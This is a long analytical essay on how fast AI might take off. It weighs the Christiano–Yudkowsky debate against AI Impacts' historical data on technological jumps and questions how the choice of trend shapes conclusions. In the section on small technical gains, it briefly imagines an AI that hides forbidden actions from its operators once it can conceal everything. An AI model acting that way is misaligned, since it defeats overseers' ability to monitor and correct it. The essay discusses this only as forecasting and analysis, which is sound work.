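Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a related case in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the essay in September 2021, and the two then argued in an online chat and published the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the economy. If a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a somewhat weaker AI, and collected six months of enormous profits.

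Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate. Christiano calls the predicted path a slow takeoff, but doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, several times faster than today. He gave about a one-third chance that takeoff would be fast instead.

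Growth with no jumps can still count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test. On the simplest hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so a four-year doubling is followed by a two-year one and then a one-year one, and the takeoff counts as slow. If the world economy instead followed the steeper hyperbola that fits the British warships, each doubling would take an eighth as long as the one before, so a four-year doubling would be followed by a six-month one. The first one-year period in which output doubled would then begin before the four years were over, and the takeoff would count as fast.

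*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from a fast but continuous one. AI Impacts' record of past jumps is evidence about the discontinuous kind. Even if no technology had ever jumped, AI could still accelerate too quickly for governments to respond.

### Small technical gains with large effects

Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful technology has precursors, but he denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology has even 10% of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, its pile of uranium and graphite was very nearly able to sustain one, yet it produced almost no power. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

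He expects AI to have thresholds of this sort in its behavior. Suppose an AI wants something that its operators would forbid. If it can hide 95% of its actions, it has good reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it. That reason disappears once it can hide everything, so a small improvement in its ability to hide could completely change its behavior.

Alexander's main example comes from evolution. He notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second led to mathematics and spaceships.

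Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could leave easy improvements in those abilities unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has no sales department. When it finally hires salespeople, its sales rise sharply, but only because it had neglected something obvious. AI companies try to make their systems useful, so they should find such improvements early, while the systems are still weak.

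Yudkowsky answers that the human case still shows what is possible, because a modest change to a chimpanzee's brain was enough to produce a mind that could build nuclear reactors, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. Alexander came away thinking people should not give the chimpanzee example too much weight.

Christiano has the better argument about abilities that companies work hard to improve. His argument also fits AI Impacts' finding that measures of a product's overall performance jump less than its individual features do. But it is little reassurance about abilities that nobody is trying to improve or measure. A company has no commercial reason to make its AI good at hiding things from its staff, but that ability could appear as a side effect of other improvements, much as the human ability to do science did.

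### Investment, secrets and bets

The two also disagree about how thoroughly companies explore a field. Christiano expects so much money to go into AI that no project can get far ahead by finding a neglected approach. Yudkowsky thinks that decisive inventions often come from the edge of a large field. The Wright brothers' budget was tiny compared with what the world spent on improving travel. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, came from a team of about 15 people at DeepMind, which could use Google's computers. Yudkowsky thinks Christiano's forecast assumes a world without secrets, the investor Peter Thiel's term for truths that people could discover but few have noticed.

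Christiano attributes AlphaGo's leap to a change in effort. Individual programmers had set the previous records in Go, and then a large laboratory joined in. That kind of leap is harder when spending in a field is already high. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

Economic statistics may not settle the matter in time. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on its usual trend until shortly before a catastrophe, so steady growth until then would not count against his view. He thinks regulations and slow organizations prevent good technology from having much effect. He says companies can already design a vaccine in about a day but then need years to get permission to sell it.

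Christiano pressed Yudkowsky for something they could test sooner, and they discussed Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model. Christiano guessed that its income would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. They did not agree on a bet.

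Since then, AI's ability to program has improved in many steps, as Christiano predicted. This is a modest success for Christiano, who took the greater risk of being wrong. It barely counts against Yudkowsky, whose theory is mostly about what happens after AI passes a threshold. But because his theory fits both stagnation and a massive leap, the years before the threshold can't provide much evidence for it either.

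Alexander lists nuclear weapons, Bitcoin, the Wright brothers and AlphaGo among Yudkowsky's preferred comparisons, and chess programs, computers, the world economy and ships among Christiano's. People on LessWrong call this sort of exchange "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer with another analogy. Ships are an odd choice for Christiano's side, since the Great Eastern is one of AI Impacts' ten clearest large jumps.

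Yudkowsky wants to avoid arguing from analogies by taking an inside view, which means reasoning about how an AI would work and improve itself. But as Astral Codex Ten points out, he keeps comparing chimpanzees with humans, which is also an analogy. An inside view needs evidence about the mechanism, and in 2021 neither man had much evidence about AI systems that do AI research.

### How major inventions begin

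*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) examines what usually happens around a major invention, rather than whether technologies jump. It uses cases that AI Impacts had gathered, such as flight, the telegraph, the laser and penicillin. It leaves out many of the records for large ships and tall buildings, which seem to have happened mainly because someone had the money and the desire to build something huge, not because methods or materials had changed much.

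Korzekwa finds that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic cable took a whole day to send a message of a few hundred characters, and it failed after three weeks. The first laser's spot was too faint for its makers to photograph for publication. Korzekwa's explanation is that people who want to reach a milestone first will sacrifice everything else. For example, the crew that flew a wartime bomber across the Atlantic needed range, so they could give up its capacity to carry bombs.

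Improvement tends to be fast after the underlying technology changes. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but after the laser was invented in 1960, it doubled every six months for over 15 years, or about a thousandfold every five years. The speed of Atlantic crossings took about 300 years to double under sail, about 50 years to double under steam, and less than 40 to double twice with aircraft. Computer hardware is an exception, because its progress stayed remarkably smooth even when the underlying technology changed.

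Korzekwa also finds that notable advances often come shortly before the famous one. Brighter lamps and explosive flashes preceded the laser, and an earlier "magic bullet" drug against infection preceded penicillin. He admits this may only reflect the general acceleration of technology between 1700 and about 1950. His last pattern is that experts disagree about what will work until someone makes it work. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, had widely different estimates of the explosion's size, and some thought the bomb would not go off.

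If AI follows these patterns, a dangerous new ability should first appear in a system that works poorly, which would give people some warning. The warning could be short, because rapid improvement would probably follow. Experts would still be arguing about whether the ability was possible when someone demonstrated it, so their disagreement today is weak evidence of how close it is.

These findings are weaker than the counts of discontinuities. Korzekwa did not test them statistically, and he gives about a 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong. Most of his cases came from the search for discontinuities, so his sample probably includes too few technologies that developed without a clear first version.

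Korzekwa's clearest and most worrying exception is the first nuclear weapon, which worked well enough to destroy a city. He thinks this was because its builders were working in secret, in a hurry, and with extremely scarce material, so they had to solve the practical problems before they tested anything. He warns that a multi-billion-dollar government project could likewise produce an AI that is dangerous in its first version. AI companies can usually try out ideas on small models, which makes their work more like the laser's development, but they have more reason to get a training run right the first time as runs become more expensive.

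### Could AI be more like a big ship?

A reader of Korzekwa's post suggested that AI might resemble large ships and buildings because it might consist mostly of scaled-up versions of existing things, possibly even of today's systems. If so, Korzekwa excluded the cases most relevant to AI.

He replied that this "doesn't seem crazy". He said building heights followed the underlying technology very badly, because people built high only when they wanted to. If AI behaved the same way, its first dangerous system could arrive years after it became technically possible and be powerful from the start. He doubted this would happen, because the AI abilities that people worry about are worth far more than a building's height, so he expected someone to develop them promptly. But he noted that penicillin went undeveloped for a decade despite being very valuable.

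Much of the fourfold yearly rise in computation used to train AI came from spending more, which gives the reader's suggestion some support. A company willing to outspend everyone else could produce a jump without any new idea, as the Great Eastern's owners did in ship size.

The same growth limits how large such a jump could be. A company that uses ten times as much computation as the trend predicts is only about 1.7 years ahead, because at fourfold growth a year everyone else will reach that amount by then. Overspending put the Great Eastern four centuries ahead of the warship trend because ordinary ships were growing so slowly.

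### What physics predicted about nuclear weapons

Another reader thought the search for patterns was a mistake. In the early twentieth century, measurements of atomic masses could have shown that splitting uranium would release roughly a million times as much energy as the same weight of chemical explosive. Someone who studied the trend in explosives would have seen energy per unit of mass rise by only about 20% in a century. The reader concluded that forecasters should study a technology's physical limits, even when the theory is incomplete, rather than its resemblance to earlier inventions.

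This is right about the size of the jump. But no one could have told from the atomic masses that a bomb would exist in 1945, which depended on a war and a huge government project, or that the first device would be useful. In reply, Korzekwa pointed out that the laser's physical advantage over other light sources was at least as large, yet the first laser was nearly worthless. The uranium for the first bomb dropped on Japan cost roughly a billion dollars, which discouraged its builders from making a bad one just to learn from it.

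Nobody has a theory of AI that serves the same purpose as those atomic masses. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two, but they object that nobody knows which height on the line matters. Researchers can extrapolate perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but they could not have known what perplexity corresponds to a given skill at chess without running the model. They also can't tell in advance at what point an AI could kill everyone.

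Forecasters can partly answer this by choosing a better metric. METR's time horizon has a practical meaning, because a company knows roughly what a month of a programmer's work is worth. DeepMind's safety plan also cites a study that predicted scores on broad collections of tests fairly well. So forecasters can sometimes predict when AI will reach a given level of a measured skill.

Yudkowsky and Soares are still right that the trend does not predict decisive abilities. An AI that completes month-long programming tasks may or may not be able to deceive its operators or direct a research program. By the same argument, the trend does not show that those abilities are far away.

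### Electricity and the speed of adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI with electricity. They describe AI as a normal technology today, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommend treating it as one. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean unimportant. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. In slides on the same work, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

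The comparison relies on how past technologies were adopted, not how they were invented. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens quotes and criticizes a passage claiming that past technological revolutions show adoption to be slow and uncertain. The history of work in the United States supports the passage's claim. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) measured changes in the American labor market back to 1880 and found that steam power and electricity disrupted it profoundly, but over decades. The years from 1990 to 2017, which include the spread of personal computers and the internet, were less disruptive than any earlier period they measured.

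Deming and his colleagues think AI could be as important as those older technologies, in which case it is too early to judge its effects. They also report four signs that the labor market has recently begun to change faster, possibly because of technology. The history they describe is a good reason to doubt that a new AI model will transform most jobs within a year or two of its release, but AI could still spread faster than electricity did.

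One objection to the comparison is that AI replaces a different kind of work. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that when machines took over physical work, people could turn to mental work. If machines take over mental work too, it is unclear what people will turn to next.

This mainly concerns how large the change will eventually be, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of it while still expecting the change to take decades. It affects the speed only if AI can do some of the work of adoption. An AI system might help a company reorganize around AI, whereas an electric motor could not help redesign a factory. But AI couldn't as easily remove the laws, contracts and habits that also slow adoption.

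Yudkowsky largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions will be slow to use AI. They think slow adoption will help society keep control, but he thinks it will only hide the danger. He argues that a self-driving car needs a regulator's approval before it can change the economy, while a prototype inside a laboratory can cause a catastrophe without anyone's approval. The electricity analogy is therefore strong evidence about jobs and productivity, but weak evidence about what AI might do before most people use it. It is also weak where the developer is the main user, as when AI companies use their own systems to improve the next ones, because adoption can then be very fast.

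### Ships and AI on four features

Some of these disagreements are easier to judge if one asks which features produced the pattern in the ship data and whether AI shares them.

| Feature | Ships | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the metric the main goal? | No. Size was useful, but only one quality among many | Partly. Tests measure some skills that users want |
| How much effort pursues it? | Steady effort by navies within their budgets, and occasional large private projects | Very heavy effort by many competing companies |
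| Do thresholds matter? | Yes. Iron removed a limit on the length of hulls | Probably, especially where AI works without supervision |
| Does the product speed its own improvement? | Hardly | Increasingly |

The first two features suggest that AI's usefulness should grow more smoothly than the size of ships. The owners of the Great Eastern could break the size record by accepting poor profits, and an AI company can similarly train a model to excel on one test. But to make a model several years ahead of its rivals' models in usefulness, the company would have to find improvements that many well-funded competitors had missed. This is harder than building a record-size ship at poor profits, though AlphaGo showed that it is possible.

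Thresholds make a jump more likely. AI Impacts considers the argument that a machine must be adequate at every part of a job before it can replace a person, and by then will be far better than people at some parts. For example, a self-driving car that is safe in all conditions might be much better than a human driver at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replies that people usually adopt such abilities earlier, one at a time, as drivers already do when they use computers to navigate. But this isn't always possible, since a computer's fast reactions are of little use to a driver who is still steering.

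A simple calculation shows why the last human step could matter so much. Suppose AI does a share $f$ of a job in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual pace. The job then gets done faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

Automating half of a job makes it go twice as fast, and automating 90% makes it go ten times as fast. At 99%, it goes a hundred times as fast, and at 100%, its speed depends only on how fast the machines work.

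Christiano has a good reply to this. As AI improves, it will also become able to do the remaining steps, only somewhat worse than people. Companies will stop waiting for people once the delay outweighs the extra quality. On that view, people would be improving the output only modestly by the time they left the process, so their departure would not cause a jump. The reply fails for steps that an AI cannot do at all, or that a law reserves for people.

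### When AI improves AI

The fourth feature separates AI most clearly from ships, aircraft and electricity. Better ships helped the economy, and a richer economy could afford better ships, but the effect was slow and indirect. AI systems can write the programs and run the experiments that lead to the next AI system.

AI Impacts did not think a feedback loop was enough reason to expect a jump. Feedback loops are common and rarely become strong enough to dominate everything else. It wanted a specific reason to think AI's loop would be unusually fast and persistent, or a quantitative model showing that it would be.

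Yudkowsky's reason is that a feedback loop can behave very differently on either side of a threshold. In a nuclear reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split further atoms. If each neutron leads on average to $k$ neutrons in the next generation, one neutron becomes $k^n$ after $n$ generations. He compares $k = 0.999$ with $k = 1.001$, a difference of 0.2%. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has nearly died out, with about 0.00005 neutrons for each one at the start, while the second has grown to about 22,000.

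Christiano answers that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. If one system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, an earlier system could have done so in a month, and would have reached that power first.

The reactor example supports each of them on a different point. Yudkowsky is right that a tiny change in $k$ can determine whether growth continues. But how fast output grows depends on the length of a generation. At $k = 1.001$, output doubles in 693 generations. A neutron generation lasts a small fraction of a second, so a reactor can do this very quickly. If a generation of AI improvements took a month, the same doubling would take 58 years. For AI to take off suddenly, either $k$ must rise well above 1 or the time between improvements must become very short.

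Yudkowsky expects AI to shorten that time. In a partly imaginary argument, he asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why the power of computer chips should keep doubling every year and a half if the researchers were minds running a million times as fast as human ones. Such minds would do a year and a half of human thinking in about 47 seconds. Alexander concedes that other things would then limit the pace, and factories are an obvious example. Even so, an old trend can depend on the speed of human thought without anyone noticing, because that speed had never changed.

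Even Christiano's gradual version is quick. In one of his examples, AI doubles the speed of AI research, then doubles it again six months later and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would happen within a year of the first. Something would have to interrupt them, but research could become much faster before then.

Economists have tried to measure whether research on software could sustain such acceleration, but the estimates in DeepMind's safety plan are too imprecise to settle the question. The best data describe chess programs improved by people rather than AI systems that improved themselves.

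There was some direct evidence by October 2026, when OpenAI's agents were completing an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If AI did 46% of all the company's research work instantly, and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go about 1.9 times as fast. The real effect is probably smaller, because agents did worse on longer tasks, people must check their work, and experiments still take computer time.

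Anthropic's own capability index has also risen almost twice as fast since October 2025. Claude speeding up Anthropic's research could explain this, but so could a larger budget or catching up with competitors. The faster rise also doesn't show that the research sped up by the same factor.

A strong feedback loop should keep accelerating progress across the field. But Epoch AI's index has risen at a roughly steady pace since it sped up in 2024, and METR's latest estimate of the doubling time for time horizons is no shorter than its earlier estimate for models released since 2024. AI may have helped sustain progress as improvements got harder to find, but these figures don't show it accelerating progress further.

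*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* proposes a stricter test, under which AI would break with the normal pattern of technology if systems materially improved their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight. The 2026 evidence does not meet this test. OpenAI's figures cover tasks that its researchers hand to agents, and models designed AI tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Humans' remaining contribution seems to be mostly judgment about which research is worth doing.

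That could change without any clear warning in the data. Suppose each round of AI improvements leads to a next round $k$ times as large. With $k = 0.9$, the total after three rounds is 2.7 times the first round's improvement, and with $k = 1.1$ it is 3.3 times. Measurement errors could easily hide that difference. After 20 rounds the totals are 8.8 and 57, and only the second keeps growing without limit. We can't estimate $k$ for AI from the history of ships and aircraft, because people did the research that improved them.

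## How can the choice of trend decide the conclusion?

Two people can study the same technology with the same accurate data and disagree about whether progress jumped. The Great Eastern was anywhere from 9 to more than 1,800 years ahead of its time, depending on where the warship trend starts and which curve one draws. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead in energy per kilogram but showed no clear advance in energy per dollar. Researchers call such defensible choices "researcher degrees of freedom". Some jumps appear under nearly every choice, so the historical record is still useful, but a single figure in years means little without the figures that other reasonable choices would give.

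### Sixteen trends for one ship

AI Impacts got its figure of 416 years for the Great Eastern by comparing it with a warship of 1855, on an exponential trend that starts in 1637. Another reasonable comparison is with the Duke of Wellington of 1852, which measured 3,759 tons. The Great Eastern, six years later, measured 22,990 tons.

To convert the difference into years, one needs an earlier ship to fix the rate of growth. Suppose that ship is the Hibernia of 1804, at 2,530 tons. For an exponential trend, the jump is

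$$D = \frac{\ln(22{,}990/3{,}759)}{\ln(3{,}759/2{,}530)/48} - 6 \approx 214 \text{ years}$$

A linear trend between the same two warships raises the record by 25.6 tons a year. At that rate, the Great Eastern's extra 19,231 tons would have taken 751 years, so the ship was 745 years early. The table repeats the calculation for four starting ships and four curves, including the simple hyperbola and the steeper, cubic one that AI Impacts used.

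| Start of trend | Linear | Exponential | Simple hyperbola | Cubic hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1637 (1,522 tons) | 1,842 | 425 | 116 | 9 |
| 1701 (1,883 tons) | 1,542 | 390 | 121 | 16 |
| 1804 (2,530 tons) | 745 | 214 | 77 | 15 |
| 1839 (3,104 tons) | 376 | 117 | 46 | 11 |

Starting the exponential trend in 1839 instead of 1637 cuts the ship's lead over the trend, measured in years, by almost three-quarters. The shape of the curve matters even more, since changing from a straight line to the cubic hyperbola, with a 1637 start, divides the lead by about 200. The start year hardly matters on the cubic hyperbola. All four versions reach infinity between 1867 and 1874, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most 16 years early.

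Some choices matter less. AI Impacts used HMS Marlborough, the record holder of 1855, instead of the Duke of Wellington, but with an exponential trend from 1804, either ship gives 214 years.

Fifteen of the sixteen trends put the Great Eastern at least ten years ahead, so it is hard to deny that it was a discontinuity. It is less certain that it was a large one. Ten of the sixteen figures exceed a hundred years, but four of those come from straight lines, which are the hardest to defend because record tonnage grew by about 6 tons a year before 1804 and more than 25 a year afterwards. Of the twelve figures from other trends, six are above a hundred years and six are below.

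### Where a trend begins and ends

In AI Impacts' data on Atlantic crossings, a voyage around the year 999 averaged 2.7 knots, Columbus's first voyage averaged 3.3, and his second, a year later, averaged almost 6. The trend between the first two crossings was so slow that Columbus's second voyage was 1,465 years ahead of it. AI Impacts doesn't count this jump as robust, because the trend has only two points and nobody had been trying to set a record.

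An analyst must also decide when a burst of progress counts as a new trend. The land speed record changed pace abruptly several times, but Grace found no discontinuity when she compared each record with the average rate of progress since the first record. She notes that the same data contain several discontinuities of more than ten years if one expects short-term trends to continue.

The choice of period also affects the base rate. Grace counts nine robust discontinuous events since 1900, seven of them by 1960. That is slightly more than one per decade up to 1960 and about one every thirty years since. A forecaster who thinks only recent technology resembles AI would therefore expect far fewer jumps, but would be basing that estimate on only two events.

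The choice of technology can have a similar effect. Trends in the size of objects, such as ships and towers, each had more than five discontinuities, while particle accelerator performance improved fairly smoothly. In METR's data on AI, the choice of starting year alone changed the one-year-ahead forecast by a factor of almost five.

### The same invention on another metric

The first nuclear weapons were about 6,800 years ahead of an exponential trend in explosive power for a given weight. In *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, AI Impacts also used a trend that ignores early gunpowder, and the weapons were still more than 3,000 years ahead.

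The cost figures are very different. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. An additional Nagasaki-type bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project over the nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests raises that figure to about $111,000.

These estimates are weak. The cost of one bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot told an admiral before takeoff that it had cost about $25 million. Because the TNT price covers only the explosive while the nuclear figure covers the whole weapon, a fairer comparison might favor nuclear weapons somewhat more. But these figures are not evidence of an improvement in cost comparable to the leap in energy per kilogram.

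Whether the first Atlantic telegraph cable was faster than a ship depends on the length of the message. The cable took about sixteen and a half hours to transmit 98 words from Queen Victoria, or about six words an hour. At that speed, 1,400 words would take nearly ten days, and Grace calculates that anything longer would have arrived sooner by ship.

In *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, AI Impacts uses a message of 140 characters, a length it chose "somewhat arbitrarily". For that message, the cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in ship speed. AI Impacts puts the cable's speed at the equivalent of 455 knots, when ship speeds were rising by about 0.2 knots a year. If each character took the same time to send, the cable was 146 years ahead for a message of 1,400 characters and only 38 years ahead for one of 2,800.

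AI Impacts also limited the metric to messages across the Atlantic, which excludes methods that worked only over land, such as chains of signal towers. It expected this narrower metric to make a jump more likely.

The Eiffel Tower beat the Washington Monument by 131 meters in 1889. That gain put it about 9,400 years ahead of the trend for all structures ever built, but 54 years ahead of the trend for those still standing. The all-time height record had grown by an average of only 1.4 centimeters a year since 10,000 BC. The record for standing structures was lower, at 147 meters in 1874, because several taller medieval spires had been lost. It then rose by 2.2 meters a year.

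The method gives an odder result for Rouen Cathedral, which became the tallest standing structure in 1876 by less than four meters. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* lists this as a jump of more than a hundred years of progress, and the underlying calculation gives 307. The researchers were still using the slow average rate since 10,000 BC for Rouen, but had switched to the faster recent trend by the time of the Eiffel Tower. Rouen's gain of less than four meters therefore counts as almost six times as many years of progress as the tower's gain of 131 meters.

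### Records, typical cases and the size of a jump

AI Impacts mostly studied records, but a record can jump while ordinary practice hardly changes. Suppose someone adds the Great Eastern to a merchant fleet of a hundred ships of about 1,000 tons each. The median ship is no larger than before, but the average size rises by about 22%. That equals 46 years of progress at 0.43% a year, the growth rate behind the 416-year figure.

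Records show what someone can build, and averages or medians show what most people use. A forecaster worried about a single dangerous AI system should follow the records, while one interested in jobs should pay more attention to the systems that most companies use.

As with AI, a large improvement on a fast trend can look small when jumps are measured in years ahead of trend. In 1999, physicists slowed light in a material almost 5,900 times as much as the previous record, but slow-light research had been moving so quickly that this was only 37 years ahead of trend. Rouen Cathedral improved on its predecessor by about 3% but was 307 years ahead.

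Some metrics depend on a choice that few readers would notice. AI Impacts' record for altitude includes pellets launched into space in 1957. Because the pellets kept moving away from Earth, the researchers had to choose when to measure their altitude, and they chose one day after launch. At the constant 10 kilometers a second that their figure implies, the pellets were 35 years ahead of trend after a day, but would have been 18 years ahead after an hour and 67 years ahead after a year.

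### Kurzweil's milestones

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made some of the best-known charts of accelerating progress. One in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) covers milestones from the early history of life to modern technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line that runs down towards the present, which Kurzweil takes as evidence that the pace of change keeps increasing.

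Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, criticized the choice of events. The gaps between milestones measure the pace of change only if the milestones are about equally important, and no agreed scale exists for comparing the first cells with the first computers. People also remember more events from the recent past, which can produce Kurzweil's line even if change is not accelerating.

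Suppose a historian lists events that happened 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. Each is half as old as the one before. If an event happened $a$ years ago and the next happened $qa$ years ago, where $q$ is a constant fraction, the gap between them is

$$g = (1-q)a, \qquad \log g = \log a + \log(1-q)$$

Historians may list more recent events because they remember them better, and their milestones can then form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, whatever year they write in. Someone who made such a list in 1500 would have found that change was accelerating towards 1500. Real acceleration could produce the same line, so the chart cannot distinguish faster change from better memory of recent events. Telling them apart would require a rule for choosing milestones that doesn't depend on when the list is made.

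Modis had worked with similar lists and fitted an S-curve, which implies that change will slow down. So even people who accept the milestones can disagree about the future because they choose different curves. Kurzweil's charts of computing power per dollar are more reliable because analysts can measure a machine's speed and price, but they still have to decide which machines to include.

### Can every jump be made to look smooth?

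A critic of Korzekwa's article on major inventions argued that if a determined researcher can always find some metric, over some period, on which progress looks smooth, then the claim that technology progresses continuously fits every possible history and is useless for forecasting. Suppose an AI improved itself from modest to overwhelming ability in a single day. If each version was only slightly better than the last, a later historian could plot the versions as a smooth curve and conclude that AI had developed as continuously as everything else.

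AI Impacts' rules against contrived metrics partly address this problem. One contrived metric in its methodology is the average weekly rate at which one grocery store delivered seltzer to Katja Grace's street, over the period when her household discovered that the store had the cheapest seltzer. The rules also exclude close copies of metrics already known to jump, such as explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb.

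These rules mainly prevent researchers from inventing jumps, and do much less to prevent them from making progress look smoother than it was, which was the critic's complaint. The rule against close copies was also hard to apply consistently. AI Impacts counted passenger speed and weapon speed across the Atlantic as separate trends, although the two records were the same until 1957.

AI Impacts reported ten large jumps, including nuclear weapons, rather than explaining every jump away, so the objection does not work against its main results. The objection is much stronger against someone who responds to each of those jumps by switching to a smoother metric. People can also switch to a metric that shows a larger jump. The critic pointed out that the first Atlantic cable cut signal delay by a factor of more than ten million as soon as it was turned on.

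Changing the metric is legitimate if a theory gives a reason for it. AI Impacts examined the cost of nuclear weapons because some theories predict smooth progress much more strongly for cost than for energy per kilogram. If the first bombs had delivered energy at a hundredth of the price of TNT, that would have been strong evidence against such a theory. Paul Christiano's prediction about how fast the world economy will double can also be proven wrong, because he named both the metric and the time limits in advance.

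### Selective analysis without intent

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argue in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that results can be biased even if a researcher runs only one analysis, rather than trying many and publishing the one they like. The researcher makes a sensible choice of analysis after looking at the data, but would have made a different sensible choice if the data had looked different. The published result then depends on a set of possible analyses that nobody ran.

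In the AI Impacts ship-size study, the researchers judged by eye when warship growth stopped looking linear, and they reached different dates for tonnage and displacement. Each date is reasonable, and nothing suggests that anyone chose them to get a particular result, but the dates still depend on what the data happened to look like.

Decisions about where to look for more data can have the same effect. After finding that Warrior was 77 years early, AI Impacts checked the ship's displacement and briefly searched for French or other foreign ships that might remove the jump, but found none. Its researchers also took particular care with the years just before other apparent jumps. Korzekwa reports that the earlier progress they found often shrank or removed the jump. This extra work catches false jumps, but periods that look smooth get less scrutiny, so real jumps there are easier to miss.

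Even the rules for handling uncertain records can change the result. If sources put a record somewhere between 10 and 12 units, AI Impacts normally uses 10. If it knows only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, it uses 2015. The next jump looks bigger if the figure for the old record is too low, and smaller if the date for the new record is too late.

### What other methods would change in the ship study

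One remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the choices before looking at the data. AI Impacts wrote down its methods as they stood in December 2019, after different people had worked on the project for at least four years, so they were not a plan made in advance. For the ship-size study, a preregistered plan would have named the measure of size, the starting year, the curve and the fleet.

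If the plan had required an exponential trend throughout, the number of discontinuities in warship tonnage would have fallen from ten to eight, because the Royal Sovereign of 1701 and the Royal George of 1756 would each have been only about eight years early. The Great Eastern would still have been 416 years early. But such a strict plan would also have left out the hyperbola, the most interesting result in the study. A good plan would let the researchers report such discoveries if they labeled them as ideas to test on other data.

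Preregistration is less effective for famous history, because researchers usually already know the outcome. Anyone who plans a study of ship sizes has probably heard of the Great Eastern. AI Impacts came across the ship while investigating something else, and then built a comparison around it.

A random sample of trends would deal with this problem better. Researchers could list many technologies and several ordinary metrics for each, then choose which to study at random. They might draw the size of the largest ship, but they might equally draw the cost of carrying a ton of freight. The Great Eastern lost money for years, so it might not count as progress on freight cost.

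Grace lists a more random sample among the project's open questions. If 32% of all trends contain a large robust discontinuity, as in AI Impacts' collection, a random sample of 38 should include about twelve that do. If the true share is closer to Nuño Sempere's guess of 8%, it should include about three. Chance could move the 32% estimate by about 15 percentage points either way, so even a sample this small could distinguish the two claims, though it would not give a precise rate. The hard part would be finding good data for randomly chosen metrics. If researchers dropped every trend without a long record, the sample would no longer be random.

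Researchers can also publish the result for every reasonable combination of choices, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. The sixteen figures for the Great Eastern are a small example. A full version would add displacement, other fleets and other ways of measuring hull length. For Warrior, the result ranges from 7 to 106 years depending on the choices, so AI Impacts' figure of 77 seems more precise than it is when reported alone.

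Someone still has to decide which combinations are reasonable. The median of the sixteen figures for the Great Eastern is about 119 years, but adding more straight-line trends would raise it without adding any information about ships. It is therefore better to identify which choices change the answer and argue about those than to average all the results.

### Description and prediction

Some disagreements about the right curve arise because people are asking different questions. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, distinguishes asking how technology progressed from asking how well a forecaster would have done at the time. We can use everything known today to answer the first question, but only what people could have known then to answer the second.

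His example is the speed of Atlantic steamships before the first non-stop flight in 1919. At the time, the trend could have been linear or exponential. Later ships showed that it was linear, so a historian should use a straight line, which puts the flight 352 years ahead of the trend. A forecaster in 1919 might reasonably have used an exponential curve, which puts it about 101 years ahead on the same data. The flight would have surprised that forecaster much less than the historian's figure suggests.

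People at the time also lacked information historians have since collected. Korzekwa thinks it plausible that in 1945 nobody knew the state of both the American and the German nuclear programs. In other cases, people knew something the graph leaves out. The second Atlantic cable was 1,335 years ahead of trend, mostly because the first had worked so badly. An observer in the 1860s would have asked how soon someone could pay for and lay a normal cable, and would have had little use for a trend line through the earlier records.

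AI Impacts concentrated on describing past trends. Korzekwa says this makes it easier to compare technologies and reuse the results, and avoids guessing what an imaginary forecaster would have thought. He adds that it is easier to build a study of prediction on a good description than the reverse. But people who use the results to forecast AI, like the forecaster in 1919, have no later data to show which curve is right.

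Testing the ship study on withheld data puts it in that position. Each curve's prediction in the table uses only the 1637 record and the record at the date of the forecast. The table compares that prediction with the largest warship the Royal Navy later built.

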